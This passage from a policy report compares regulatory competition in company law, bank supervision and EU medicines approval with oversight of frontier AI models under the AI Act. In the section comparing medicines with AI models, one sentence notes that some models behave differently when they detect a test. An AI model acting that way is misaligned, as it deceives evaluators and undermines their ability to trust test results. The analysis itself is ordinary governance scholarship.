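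Ralph Winter, another legal scholar, replied in 1977 that if Delaware law let managers exploit shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would then find it harder to raise money and would be more exposed to takeovers. Managers therefore had a reason to choose a state whose law investors liked.

Later writers turned this into a contest between a race to the bottom and a race to the top. *Trapped in a Metaphor* (Ahdieh, 2009) argues that the race metaphor has obscured at least as much as it has revealed. Cary and Winter agreed on far more than they disagreed on, and Winter used the phrase "race to the top" only in later work and soon backed away from it.

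The evidence gives Winter some support. *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, which analyses where companies incorporated between 1995 and 2013, finds that most dislike laws that protect managers, such as obstacles to takeovers. Yet competition between states also produced different laws for different kinds of company. Nevada, whose law is very protective of managers, gained a sizeable share of the incorporation market because small firms liked its law.

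Winter's argument works only if the people whom a bad law would hurt can see the problem and penalise the company for it. Shareholders can do this by selling their shares. A hospital that buys access to a model can do it to some extent, by asking for test results and choosing another provider if the results are poor. But if a criminal uses a model to shut down the hospital's computers, the hospital may never have been the provider's customer. Cary's pessimism therefore seems better founded for systemic risk.

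### Sinn's selection principle

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn gave a more general reason for pessimism in *The Selection Principle and Market Failure in Systems Competition* (1997). Sinn argues that because governments take on tasks that markets do badly, competition between governments brings the market back "through the backdoor", along with the original failure. In one of his three models, governments compete on quality standards, and the resulting "competition of laxity" leaves standards too low.

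Sinn (2002), in *The New Systems Competition*, shows how competition between countries could weaken bank supervision. A bank that fails can lose no more than its own capital, so a bank with little capital has a reason to make risky loans. Its creditors cannot tell whether it is careful, and strict supervision solves that problem. But when many of the creditors live abroad, a national supervisor can be lenient and help its own banks at the foreign creditors' expense. The country gains more from leniency as the foreign share of creditors rises.

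AI models fit this pattern fairly well. Customers cannot easily check a model's dangerous abilities, and most of the people at risk live outside the provider's home state. If that state has 1% of the Union's population, 99% of the potential victims in the Union live in other states. Banks differ in that their creditors have at least chosen to lend to them.

Supporters of competition reply that it forces badly run governments to learn from better ones. Sinn accepts that competition makes each government better at serving its own country, but that does not make the result good for all countries together. He also warns against concluding too quickly that Brussels should take over, because a central authority might do even worse. His principle helps identify tasks where competition is likely to fail. Whether a particular central office would do better depends on its skill and independence.

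### How often governments really race

In *Antitrust Regulation*, Lamoreaux describes how a survey of the evidence began. At a 2008 conference, Barney Frank, a senior member of the US Congress, explained that businesses were effective at fighting new rules by saying the costs would force them to move. Lamoreaux asked whether Congress had any way to judge such threats, and Frank replied that it needed scholars' help with that kind of question.

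*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveys labour law, environmental protection, company law and finance. According to the survey, a race requires firms to move across borders because of differences in regulation, and governments to design their rules with those moves in mind. It found that the two conditions rarely held at once. More often, politics within each state produced a variety of rules, and when rules did become more alike, the reason was usually deliberate harmonisation or imitation. Lamoreaux adds that scholars have overstated even the most famous example, New Jersey's campaign from 1889 to attract company charters.

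Races do happen when moving is easy. Sinn gives the example of West Germany, which announced a 10% tax on interest income in the autumn of 1987. The country imported DM 3 billion of long-term capital in the year before the announcement and exported DM 95 billion in the year after. The government withdrew the tax four months after introducing it. This was a tax rather than a safety rule, but it meets both conditions. Savers can move money by instructing a bank, which is easier than closing a factory to move production.

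How easily an AI developer can avoid a regulator depends on how oversight is designed. The AI Act's duties apply to any model on the EU market, so a provider cannot escape them by moving from Paris to San Francisco. Under mutual recognition, a provider can change authorities without relocating, much as the German savers moved only their money. The survey's reassuring findings therefore apply least to mutual recognition.

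Races are rare, but evidence from states subject to a federal minimum cannot settle what they would do without one. Peter Swire, a legal scholar, argued that competition among American states would probably cause significant failures if the federal government repealed its minimum environmental standards. If he is right, races are rare partly because central governments have already limited how far states can go.

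Governments may copy one another's rules more often than they race to tighten or loosen them. *The Race to the Middle*, a law review article on American states, points out that companies want familiar rules, that compatible rules are more useful the more states adopt them, and that a state with mainstream rules runs less risk of federal intervention. National AI authorities would have a further reason to copy, because experts are scarce. A small authority could save a great deal of work by adopting a larger one's test methods, but it would also adopt their gaps, so its evaluation would add little to the larger authority's.

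### Pressure towards stricter standards

California has long had stricter limits on car exhaust than most of the United States. Carmakers did not want to lose such a large market, and making one cleaner car for everyone could be cheaper than making two versions. Other states and the federal government later moved towards California's limits. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in the 1990s. Companies that have already paid to meet a strict rule may lobby for it elsewhere, so that their rivals have to pay too.

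The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide even where no other government has adopted them. In Bradford's account, five things make this likely:

- the jurisdiction has a large market;
- it has the capacity to enforce its rules;
- it chooses strict rules;
- the rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers;
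- companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make different versions.

The EU has a large market, and its consumers will not move because of AI rules. The last condition, that providers cannot easily treat the EU separately, is less certain. A provider that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to train another one for Europe, so a rule that changes how it trains or tests the model would benefit users everywhere. But providers can cheaply change filters, features and release dates from country to country, or keep a product out of the EU. EU rules are therefore likely to raise standards more for training and testing than for the products people use.

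The EU's capacity to enforce its rules is also in doubt. Carmakers take exhaust limits seriously because officials can measure emissions. If the AI Office cannot evaluate a model competently, a provider has less reason to change the model for the EU, and even less to change it for other markets.

Schneiberg and Bartley (2008) survey research in which globalisation often goes together with more rules and more regulators, so the evidence does not suggest that open markets generally destroy regulation. However, the California and Brussels effects help large jurisdictions much more than small ones. If Estonia alone demanded an expensive test, a provider could stay out of Estonia, but it would be more reluctant to leave all 27 EU countries if the whole EU demanded the test.

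### Common standards and the cost of uniformity

Central rules have a drawback, which *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) includes in a model of bank regulation. In this model, as *Governance and Policy Challenges of Forming and Running a Supervisory and Regulatory Union* (Dell'Ariccia, 2016) explains, each national regulator cares about both the stability and the profits of its own banks. Stricter standards make the banks safer but less profitable.

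National bank regulators set standards that are too low because each ignores the benefits of safer banks to other countries, but takes full account of how stricter standards make its own banks less competitive against foreign ones. A central regulator considers the effects on all the countries and therefore sets higher standards. However, for political reasons, it may have to apply the same standard to countries with different needs.

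An example, which is not in either work, shows when a common standard can do better than separate ones. Suppose that, once all the effects on both countries are counted, the best standard is 4 in one country and 6 in the other. Acting alone, each country sets its standard 2 points too low. Let the loss in each country be the square of the distance from its best standard, so large errors count for much more than small ones. Separate regulators then cause a total loss of 4 + 4 = 8. A common standard of 5 misses each country's best standard by 1 and causes a loss of 1 + 1 = 2, so it is better than separate regulation. If the best standards were 2 and 8 instead, a common standard of 5 would cause a loss of 9 + 9 = 18, while separate regulators would still cause a loss of 8.

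Dell'Ariccia and Marquez expect countries to form a common bank supervisor when their financial markets are closely linked and their regulatory needs are similar. On both conditions, the case for common supervision seems stronger for frontier models than for banks. The same model reaches every member state, and one that helps someone make a pathogen is as dangerous in Athens as in Vienna. National needs differ more for AI products used in courts, schools or hospitals, where laws and languages vary.

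The model also covers unions that include only some countries. Joining is less attractive to a country whose banks compete with banks outside the union, because the union's stricter standards would put its banks at a disadvantage. When a union raises its standards, outsiders also have less to gain from joining, because the race to the bottom has already eased.

The EU is a partial union of this kind, and many of the leading AI developers are outside it. But the comparison with banks is imperfect, because bank regulators in the model set standards for their own country's banks, while the AI Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU. A French provider and an American one have the same duties there, so strict rules do not put the French firm at a disadvantage in its home market. The more likely harm to Europe is that providers release models there late or not at all.

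### When local supervisors prefer not to know

A union can try to combine local knowledge with central authority by letting national experts investigate and a central body decide. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2016) shows that this can go wrong because the national experts know what the central body will do with their findings.

Dell'Ariccia gives a simplified version with three investments. The low-risk one returns 2 with a probability of 90%, the medium-risk one 3.1 with a probability of 50%, and the high-risk one 8.5 with a probability of 15%. Their average returns are 1.8, 1.55 and 1.275, so the low-risk investment is best for society. But a bank that has borrowed all its money might pay depositors 1 if the investment succeeds and nothing if it fails, because deposit insurance covers the loss. Its average profits are then 0.9, 1.05 and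 1.125, so it chooses the high-risk investment. A bank with some capital of its own has more to lose and may choose the medium-risk one.

A supervisor that discovers a risky investment can force the bank to switch to the low-risk one. Intervening has a cost for the supervisor, perhaps because it embarrasses the supervisor or damages a national champion. Suppose that cost is 0.4 for the local supervisor. Moving a bank out of the high-risk investment gains society 1.8 − 1.275 = 0.525, so the local supervisor would intervene. Moving a bank out of the medium-risk investment gains only 0.25, so the local supervisor would not. A central supervisor with no such cost would intervene in both cases.

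Now suppose the centre decides on interventions, but the local supervisor still inspects banks and must report what it finds. The local supervisor gains 0.125 from each high-risk bank it catches and loses 0.15 from each medium-risk bank, because the centre orders an intervention that the local supervisor considers excessive. It cannot tell the banks apart before inspecting them. Counting only the banks it catches, it does better by not looking hard if more than about 45% of them are medium-risk. The centre cannot see how hard the local supervisor looks. If the local supervisor doesn't look hard, high-risk banks escape too, including those it would have stopped if it had been in charge.

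The result depends on how much stricter the central supervisor is than the local one. In the full model, Carletti and colleagues let the local supervisor choose its effort, which determines the probability that it discovers a bank's true risk. If the central supervisor is only slightly stricter, local effort rises because more banks fall short of the tougher standard, and banks take less risk on average. If it is much stricter, local effort can fall, possibly to zero.

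In the numerical example, intervention costs the local supervisor about twice as much as the centre. On its own, the local supervisor has a 4.1% chance of discovering a bank's risk. Under central control this falls to 1.5% at best, and there is another stable outcome in which the local supervisor does not look at all. But the average probability that the banks' investments succeed falls only slightly, from 66.9% to 66.8% in the better outcome. The example shows that centralisation can make outcomes worse, but gives little reason to expect a large loss.

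The model's central assumption, that nobody can observe effort, seems even more realistic for AI than for banks. Suppose the AI Office had to rely on a national laboratory in a country with its own leading developer. The laboratory could give the AI model fewer tools, try fewer ways around its safeguards or stop a few days early, and then truthfully report that it had found no dangerous ability. The AI Office would see only the low score, so it could not tell how hard the laboratory had tried.

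Carletti and colleagues find that if local effort falls to zero, the centre does better to hand the decision back to the local supervisor. For frontier models, that would bring back the spillover problem. Other remedies look more promising. The centre can keep the right to take over any case and send inspection teams drawn from several countries and led by its own staff. The euro area's bank supervisors already use versions of these remedies. An AI network could also assign each model to a laboratory in a country that does not host its developer.

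Abolishing local supervision in response would be a mistake. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) found in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* that American banks took more risk after a regulator closed the field offices that supervised them.

The AI Act partly avoids the problem for models, because the AI Office does not have to rely on national evaluators. The problem is greater for the AI systems the Office supervises, where it may depend on evidence from national authorities that do not welcome the resulting decision.

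### Written rules and enforcement

Governments can compete over what the law says or over how strictly they apply it. Delaware and Nevada compete over written law. In Sinn's account, lenient bank supervisors could give their banks an advantage without changing the rules.

A common regulation stops member states from competing over written rules, but they can still compete over enforcement. If the fine for a certain breach is €15 million in every member state, a company that breaks the rule expects to pay €7.5 million on average where the authority catches half of all breaches. Where the authority catches one in twenty, the expected fine is €750,000, which makes the deterrent ten times weaker. Authorities can also differ in how long they take, how they read a vague phrase such as "appropriate measures", and whether they accept a promise to improve instead of imposing a fine.

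Weak enforcement is harder to detect than weak law. Anyone can compare one jurisdiction's statute with another's, but a decision not to open an investigation usually leaves no public trace. A small number of cases may mean that companies behave well or that nobody is checking. Common rules could make the problem worse, because governments that can no longer attract companies with lenient laws can still enforce the common rules leniently.

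For general-purpose models, the AI Act removes competition inside the Union over both the text of the rules and their enforcement, since the text is the same everywhere and only the Commission enforces it. For most other AI systems, it removes only competition over the text. The procedure that can extend one country's ban to the whole Union limits the damage from a lenient authority, but a stricter authority still has to pay for the investigation. If its country bears 1% of the harm, it faces the same calculation as the small state that declined to spend 3 to save 1.

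Central enforcement also leaves the EU in competition with the rest of the world. The EU has 5–6% of the world's population, so most of the benefit from finding a dangerous flaw in a global model may go to people elsewhere. The Commission may also worry that strict enforcement will drive away investment or delay new models. It is still in a much better position than a small state, because it counts the harm to about 450 million people and a provider can avoid its supervision only by giving up the whole EU market.

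## How the European Medicines Agency pools national assessments

Since 1995, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has run a network that pools national assessments for a central decision. According to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026), companies must use this centralised procedure for medicines made with biotechnology, genes or cells, and for new treatments for cancer, diabetes, viral diseases, rare diseases and several other groups of conditions. National authorities still authorise about 90% of medicines entering the EU market, but most of these are generics, which copy existing medicines. The EU has therefore centralised authorisation of the products that need the scarcest expertise, much as the AI Act centralised oversight of general-purpose models.

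### From application to decision

Between 18 and 7 months before it applies, a company asks EMA whether its product qualifies, according to *Pre-submission*, a EUPATI training text on medicines development. EMA's committee for human medicines, to which each member state nominates one member, then appoints two of its members, a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur, to lead the assessment. Each leads a separate team, normally from a different country. The company chooses neither of them, so it cannot pick a lenient authority.

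EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* describes how the two teams then assess the company's evidence independently and write separate reports. Other committee members peer-review the reasoning in both reports, while EMA's safety committee examines the company's plan for managing risks. The teams can also recommend an inspection of a factory or trial site, which national inspectors carry out. By day 120, the committee merges the two reports into one and sends the company a list of questions.

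The clock then stops while the company prepares its answers, usually for three months. The two teams assess the answers, and by day 180 the committee adopts an updated report, which in most cases contains more questions. The clock stops again, usually for a month. If serious objections remain, the company can defend its application in person, and the committee can consult outside specialists, doctors and patients. The committee must adopt an opinion by day 210, or day 150 for a medicine that qualifies for accelerated assessment. It usually reaches a consensus. When it does not, the majority decides, and EMA publishes the dissenting members' opinions and names.

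A company that disagrees with the opinion has 15 days to ask for a re-examination. A new rapporteur and co-rapporteur then look at the disputed points, using only the data that the committee already had. In 2025, for example, the committee rejected Rezurock, a treatment for a complication of transplants in which donor cells attack the patient's organs. After a re-examination, it recommended the medicine in January 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it in 2021.

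The Commission takes the legal decision within 67 days of receiving the opinion, and it nearly always follows the committee.

This procedure makes it harder for a national authority to avoid finding problems, which Carletti and colleagues identified as a danger in bank supervision. A rapporteur's colleagues can compare its written report with a second team's report on the same evidence, so careless work is easier to spot. The protection is weaker against errors that both teams share. Both read a file that the company compiled from trials it designed, so neither is likely to find a problem that the file leaves out. FDA reviewers routinely reanalyse data on individual patients, whereas the EMA has mostly relied on companies' own analyses and is still testing the use of raw data in a pilot project.

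Supervision continues after approval. Companies must report suspected side effects and regularly reassess whether a medicine's benefits still outweigh its risks. EMA's database received more than 1.7 million reports of suspected side effects in 2025, of which 64% came from outside the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. EMA reviewed 1,201 possible warning signs, and its safety committee assessed the 60 that seemed most important. By the end of the year, 26 of these had led to new information for doctors and patients. In more serious cases, the Commission can restrict a medicine or withdraw its authorisation across the EU.

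### Who does the work

EMA coordinates the procedure, but national authorities do most of the scientific work. The network includes about 50 authorities, some of them for veterinary medicines, and more than 5,000 experts. Companies pay EMA, which passes part of the money to the authorities that did the work. According to EMA, their share in 2025 was €234.7 million of the €544.4 million in fees and charges, or 43%.

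The amounts each country received roughly show how the work is divided. They cover inspections, safety monitoring and veterinary medicines as well as new applications.

| Country | Payment in 2025 (€ million) | Share of all payments | Population (million, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 30.9 | 13.1% | 84 |
| Netherlands | 26.4 | 11.2% | 18 |
| Sweden | 22.3 | 9.5% | 11 |
| France | 18.0 | 7.7% | 68 |
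| Ireland | 13.3 | 5.6% | 5 |
| Italy | 8.5 | 3.6% | 59 |
| Estonia | 2.6 | 1.1% | 1.4 |
| Romania | 1.0 | 0.4% | 19 |
| Bulgaria | 0.06 | less than 0.1% | 6 |
| Cyprus | 0.004 | less than 0.1% | 1 |

Nine countries (the first five in the table plus Denmark, Austria, Spain and Belgium) received 70% of the money. Population explains little of how much each country received. Sweden earned more than France, and Estonia earned more than twice as much as Romania. For assessing new human medicines alone, Croatia, with fewer than four million people, earned about twice as much as Italy.

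So a network needs perhaps ten authorities that can lead an assessment, rather than 27, and a way for small countries to contribute where they have good people. The payments help sustain this expertise, because an authority can earn money from a capable team. The drawback is that Bulgaria and Cyprus are bound by decisions to which their assessors contribute almost nothing. Both have a member on the committee, but a member with few assessors at home will find it hard to challenge a rapporteur's report.

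EMA is also looking for ways to save effort on easier cases. In 2025 it began piloting the use of a single rapporteur for less complex applications for biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines), according to its *Key achievements in 2025*.

### The record beside the FDA's

EMA's *Key figures in 2025* reports that the agency received 105 applications for human medicines in 2025. That year the committee recommended 104 medicines and rejected seven, and companies withdrew 20 applications, mostly because their data were insufficient. About a fifth of these 131 cases ended without a recommendation. *EMA recommended 38 new drugs in 2025, fewer than prior year* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the 104 recommendations were EMA's second-highest total in 15 years, but that only 38 of the medicines contained an active substance new to the EU.

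The FDA is a useful comparison because it is a single central supervisor that reviews the evidence with its own staff and makes the decision itself. In 2025 it approved 46 novel drugs, 85% of them in the first round of review, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. It also sent 19 refusal letters for 18 novel drugs, as FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* reports. A refusal is often temporary, since the company can correct the problem and apply again.

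The European procedure is slower than the FDA's. From the start of the evaluation to the Commission's decision, it took an average of 434 days in 2024 and 421 in 2025. For the FDA, Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* gives a median of 11.7 months for novel drugs in 2024, or about 356 days. The 78-day gap in 2024 is only a rough estimate, because it compares an average for all kinds of medicine with a median for novel ones. But it is close to the 67 days the Commission is allowed after the scientific work is finished. If the Commission uses most of that time, much of the delay comes from separating the opinion from the decision rather than from pooling national experts.

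Companies account for much of the time through clock stops, which averaged 159 days in 2025, more than a third of the total. Citeline's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines* reports that they averaged about 205 days in 2022, longer than the assessment itself. Since September 2024 the committee has examined every request for a longer stop.

EMA also makes little use of accelerated assessment, its faster review route. Three of the 104 medicines it recommended in 2025 had gone through it. According to a six-regulator comparison reported by RAPS, EMA approved no new active substances that way in 2024 because companies withdrew the applications or EMA moved them to the standard timetable. Half of the novel drugs the FDA approved in 2025 had used at least one expedited route.

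Industry groups report a wider gap between Europe and the United States. EFPIA, the European federation of pharmaceutical companies, calculates that Europe had approved 77% of the medicines that the FDA approved in 2021, but only 38% of those it approved in 2025. The 2025 medicines have had much less time to reach Europe, so the drop does not mean that EMA's performance halved. EFPIA counts 253 new active substances approved by the FDA from 2021 to 2025 and 231 by EMA. CRA's *Europe's Pharmaceutical Innovation Gap*, published by a German industry association, finds that a substantial share of the novel medicines approved in the United States between 2016 and 2025 had no EMA authorisation. But EMA cannot approve a medicine that nobody submits, and a company may apply late or not at all because it expects low prices in Europe.

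The EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually agree when they judge the same medicine. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 applications and found that the agencies agreed on 91% to 98% of approval decisions. Most differences arose because the agencies drew different conclusions about how well a medicine worked, or because the company had sent them different data. The researchers worked for the two agencies, so they had an interest in the result, although approvals and refusals are easy to check.

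The agreement suggests that a network of national experts can reach much the same decisions as a large central staff. It is weaker evidence that the decisions are right. The two agencies review mostly the same trials, share many methods and talk regularly, so they may make the same mistakes.

### When the United Kingdom left

Brexit removed one of the network's strongest members. Before the 2016 referendum, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) led or co-led roughly a fifth of centralised assessments, according to the usual estimates. If an authority that does a fifth of the work leaves, the others have to do 25% more to make up for the loss.

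By April 2018, EMA had reassigned more than 370 medicines from British rapporteurs and co-rapporteurs to colleagues in Iceland, Norway and the other 27 member states. These colleagues took full responsibility for the medicines in March 2019. EMA also used multinational teams, in which an authority too small to handle a whole application can contribute specialists to part of one.

At the same time, EMA had to move from London to Amsterdam. In August 2018 it expected to lose about 30% of its staff, and it postponed other work, such as writing guidelines and publishing companies' clinical data, to protect the assessment of medicines. It recommended 84 new medicines in 2018, 66 in 2019 and 97 in 2020. The disruption may have contributed to the fall in 2019, but annual totals also depend on what companies submit, and the number recovered quickly. The pandemic makes later years hard to interpret.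 Clock stops were longest in 2022, but it is unclear whether the loss of British assessors contributed.

EMA is still bound by its London lease, which runs until 2039 and does not allow it to leave early. It sublets the building, but if the tenant stops paying, EMA could owe up to €328 million in rent and other charges. EMA complains that managing commercial property outside the EU diverts resources from its real work.

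The MHRA kept much of its expertise but lost its role in a far larger market. By EFPIA's count, it approved 188 new active substances between 2021 and 2025, compared with EMA's 231. It relied on decisions by EMA and other regulators for some of its approvals, so the figure of 188 overstates how much the UK assessed alone.

The network coped partly because it had nearly three years between the referendum and the final handover, and partly because other authorities had been leading assessments under the same procedure for two decades. It would have coped less well with a sudden loss, or if the MHRA had been the only authority able to assess a certain type of medicine. A network for frontier models could easily have that second weakness at first, with one or two capable laboratories and many that have never led an evaluation. EMA's network now looks less dependent on any one country than before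 Brexit, since Germany, which receives the most money, accounts for only 13% of payments.

### Cancer medicines approved without proof of longer life

The most serious criticism of EMA's decisions concerns cancer drugs. *Availability of evidence of benefits on overall survival and quality of life of cancer drugs approved by European Medicines Agency* (Davis, Naci and colleagues, BMJ, 2017) covers the 48 cancer drugs that EMA approved between 2009 and 2013, which had 68 approved uses. For 39 of these uses (57%), there was no evidence at the time of approval that the drug helped patients live longer or better. After a median of 5.4 years on the market, there was still no such evidence for 33 of the 68.

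Many of these approvals rested on indirect measures, such as how long a tumour took to grow again. These results are available sooner than survival data but do not reliably predict survival. Critics conclude that patients endure side effects, and health systems pay high prices, for medicines that may not help.

In its guidance on cancer trials, EMA accepts delayed tumour growth as a benefit to patients in most cases. Defenders of this approach point out that survival can be hard to measure, because doctors often switch patients in the comparison group to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which hides any difference in how long the two groups live. Waiting for survival data can also keep a good drug from people who will die before the results arrive. These are good reasons to approve some drugs early, but they do not explain why evidence was still missing for so many of them years later.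 Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to run a trial that might show it does not work.

The network is probably not the cause, because the FDA has a very different structure and showed a similar pattern. *Cancer Drugs Approved on the Basis of a Surrogate End Point and Subsequent Overall Survival* (Kim and Prasad, 2015) found that the FDA approved 36 of 54 cancer treatments between 2008 and 2012 on the basis of indirect measures. Later trials showed longer survival for only five of the 36. Because both agencies had accepted the same kind of evidence, their agreement gave patients little protection.

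After EMA approves a medicine, national bodies compare it with existing treatments, and each country decides whether its health system will pay for it. A country can refuse to pay for a cancer drug it finds unconvincing without disputing its authorisation. This leads to unequal access, but it also gives Europe another check on a medicine's value after the central decision.

### Fees and conflicts of interest

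EMA received 91.4% of its 2025 income from fees and other charges for its work, and 8.3% from the EU budget. Critics fear that an agency that depends on companies for income will treat them as customers. One reply is that the law sets the fees, and companies pay for an assessment even if EMA rejects the medicine. Companies also can't take a new cancer drug to a cheaper authority elsewhere in the EU.

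This reply is less convincing for annual fees. Companies pay these fees only for products on the market, and the fees made up 56% of EMA's fees and charges in 2025. Based on EMA's reported totals, an application for a new active substance brought in about €720,000 on average, and a typical innovative medicine brought in about €228,000 for each year on the market. After ten years, a company has paid roughly three times as much in annual fees for an approved medicine as it paid for the assessment. National authorities have a similar incentive, as they received €84.6 million from annual fees in 2025. These figures don't show that the money has changed any decision, and one rapporteur cannot approve a medicine alone. But a larger contribution from the EU budget would reduce the risk of fees influencing decisions.

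Conflicts of interest among experts have caused EMA more trouble in court. In March 2024, in a case brought by the French company D&A Pharma, the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to authorise Hopveus, a medicine for alcohol dependence. An expert who advised EMA during the re-examination had also been involved in developing a rival product. Reasonable doubt about the expert's impartiality was enough for the Court, without proof of bias. An expert who works on a competing product may have a reason to be too strict, whereas the usual worry about industry links is that they make experts too lenient.

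EMA responded to this and earlier judgments by tightening its rules from May 2025. An expert with a current interest in a product can no longer work on that product or on others for the same condition. People who have worked for a pharmaceutical company, advised one or run its trials must normally wait three years. EMA also checks experts' declarations against their CVs. Among 934 new experts in 2025, it found 46 incorrect declarations, 15 of which left out recent work for a drug or device company.

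The doctors who know most about a rare disease have often worked on the few trials that exist, so strict conflict-of-interest rules that exclude them all could leave EMA with independent but less knowledgeable advisers. EMA can at least look for alternatives among thousands of people in some 30 countries.

### What the 2026 reform changes

The European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of EU medicines law on 25 November 2026. The new regulation and directive enter into force on 23 December, and most provisions will apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

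The reform reduces EMA's scientific committees for human medicines from five to two and assessment time from 210 to 180 days, as EMA explains. The general committee and the safety committee will remain, with more representatives of patients and health professionals. The separate committees for children's medicines, rare diseases and advanced therapies will disappear, and EMA will support the two remaining committees with specialist advice. For medicines of major public health interest, EMA will be able to review data in phases as they become available, according to EMA slides.

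The shorter deadline will probably make only a modest difference, because it does not cover clock stops or the Commission's decision. If everything else stayed as it was in 2025, cutting 30 days would reduce the average from 421 days to 391.

Even a central agency can lose specialist knowledge when it concentrates decisions further. EMA's new structure has fewer committees, which means fewer meetings and less repeated work, but specialists who used to adopt their own opinions may in future only give advice. EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines, welcomes parts of the reform but worries about whether EMA will keep permanent expertise in paediatrics.

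### How far medicines resemble AI models

The EMA shows that national experts can share difficult technical work and still produce a single decision, but its procedure depends on several features of medicines that general-purpose AI models mostly lack.

EMA approves a medicine for a defined use. Its committee assesses whether the benefits outweigh the risks for certain patients with a certain disease, and a company that wants to add another disease needs a new assessment. In 2025 the committee recommended 89 such extensions. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. The knowledge of virology that helps a student pass an exam might help someone else make a weapon, so evaluators must examine a wide range of abilities and safeguards without knowing who will use the model or why.

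A medicine also has a fixed composition. When a company changes the ingredients, the manufacturing process or the instructions, it has to notify the regulator or ask for approval. In 2025, EMA began evaluating 8,605 changes, 1,284 of them major. An AI provider can change a model's behaviour overnight with an update, and a customer can change what the model can do by connecting it to new tools. The 421 days an average medicine takes would be far too long for such a product.

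A company normally has to test a new medicine in human trials that follow well-established methods before it can sell the medicine. National assessors then judge the results, mostly by reading, which they can do from their own offices. Giving the file to a second team is cheap and fairly safe. Evaluators of frontier models have to do much of the testing themselves, so a second team costs far more and adds to the risk of leaks. A tablet also has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, whereas some models behave differently when they detect a test.

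The need for prior approval may matter most. A medicines company cannot sell its product until the regulator approves it, so missing evidence mainly hurts the company. The companies that withdrew weak applications in 2025 had no product on the market while they looked for better data. The AI Act does not require the Commission to approve a model before release. If the AI Office asks for more information, the provider can usually keep selling the model while it prepares an answer, and may even benefit from the delay.

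Harm from a medicine falls mainly on the patient who takes it, so the EMA can weigh benefits and risks for the same people. The worst dangers of a frontier model often threaten people other than the user, so regulators would learn little about them from a favourable balance for the average user.

Some parts of EMA's procedure would still work without prior approval. A central body could choose the laboratory that evaluates a model, pay a second team to check the work and publish dissenting opinions. The closest parallel to the AI Office's task is EMA's safety monitoring, which covers products already in use. National authorities contribute a lot to it. Of the 60 warning signs that EMA's safety committee assessed in 2025, EMA had confirmed 33 and the member states 27.

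## Mutual recognition and forum shopping in medicines and medical devices

When a medicine does not have to go through the central procedure, a company that wants to sell it in several EU countries chooses which national authority does the main assessment. The other countries must accept the result unless they can point to a serious risk. The company might choose the most lenient authority, or one that does good work on time. Forum shopping is also possible with medical devices, because manufacturers choose among certifiers, most of them private, and other countries do not check the certifiers' work before the product goes on sale.

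### From constant objections to binding arbitration

After the thalidomide disaster of 1961, in which a sedative prescribed to pregnant women caused severe birth defects, many European countries began to require approval for medicines. *Mutual Recognition and the Ever-incomplete Internal Market for Pharmaceuticals* (Röttger-Wirtz, 2020) describes how slowly these countries came to accept one another's approvals. A 1965 directive required all member states to assess quality, safety and efficacy, but largely let them decide what evidence was good enough.

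In 1975 the Community created a procedure that let a company with an approval in one state ask at least five other states to follow it. Those states could refuse, and a committee of national experts discussed their objections but could not overrule them. Companies used the procedure four times in its first four years, and at least one state objected each time. After eight years, companies had filed only 41 applications.

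A 1983 reform renamed this the multi-state procedure and lowered the minimum number of other states from five to two. Every application still met objections. The authorities did not trust one another's work, and a state that objected could still make its own decision.

In the next attempt, in 1987, the committee gave its opinion on biotechnology medicines before the first state decided, rather than after. The opinion was still not binding, but national authorities followed it more often. Röttger-Wirtz attributes this to biotechnology being new, which meant national authorities had fewer established practices to defend. Frontier AI is in a similar position today, which suggests that common methods will be easier to agree on now than after 27 authorities have developed their own.

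Under a reform adopted in 1993, the most innovative medicines went through the centralised procedure from 1995, and the mutual recognition procedure replaced the multi-state procedure for the rest. Disputes between states could now go to binding arbitration. At first they rarely did, because companies withdrew their applications from the states that objected. A medicine could then be on sale in one country while a neighbouring country's authority considered it unacceptable, and the disagreement went unresolved.

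The European Union (2004) amended the law to stop companies from escaping arbitration in this way. It also added the decentralised procedure, for medicines that no member state has approved yet, and set up a formal coordination group, the CMDh, to settle disagreements. The CMDh has one representative per member state and started work in November 2005.

Companies now use these procedures on a large scale. National authorities finalised about 1,300 of them in 2019, three-quarters of which were decentralised.

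### An application step by step

Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), as later amended, a company sends an identical file to every state where it wants to sell a medicine and asks one of them to act as reference member state. That state writes the assessment report, and the others decide whether to approve it.

| Step | Mutual recognition | Decentralised procedure |
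|---|---|---|
| Starting point | At least one member state has approved the medicine | No member state has approved it |
| Reference state prepares its report | 90 days | 120 days |
| Other states approve the report | 90 days | 90 days |
| Each state issues its own authorisation | 30 days | 30 days |
| Total if nobody objects | 210 days | 240 days |

The totals exclude the time that companies take to answer questions. The company picks both the reference state and the other countries. It can leave out a country whose authority it expects to be difficult, if it accepts not selling there.

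A state can refuse to accept the report only because of a "potential serious risk to public health". The European Commission's *Guideline on the definition of a potential serious risk to public health* (2006) defines this as a significant probability that a serious hazard from the medicine will affect public health. A hazard is serious if, for example, it could kill, disable or hospitalise people. The state must weigh the risk against the medicine's benefits and explain its objection in detail. It may object that the trials do not support the company's claims, or that a copy of an existing medicine does not match the original closely enough. It cannot object merely because the assessment could have been better or because its own national policy differs.

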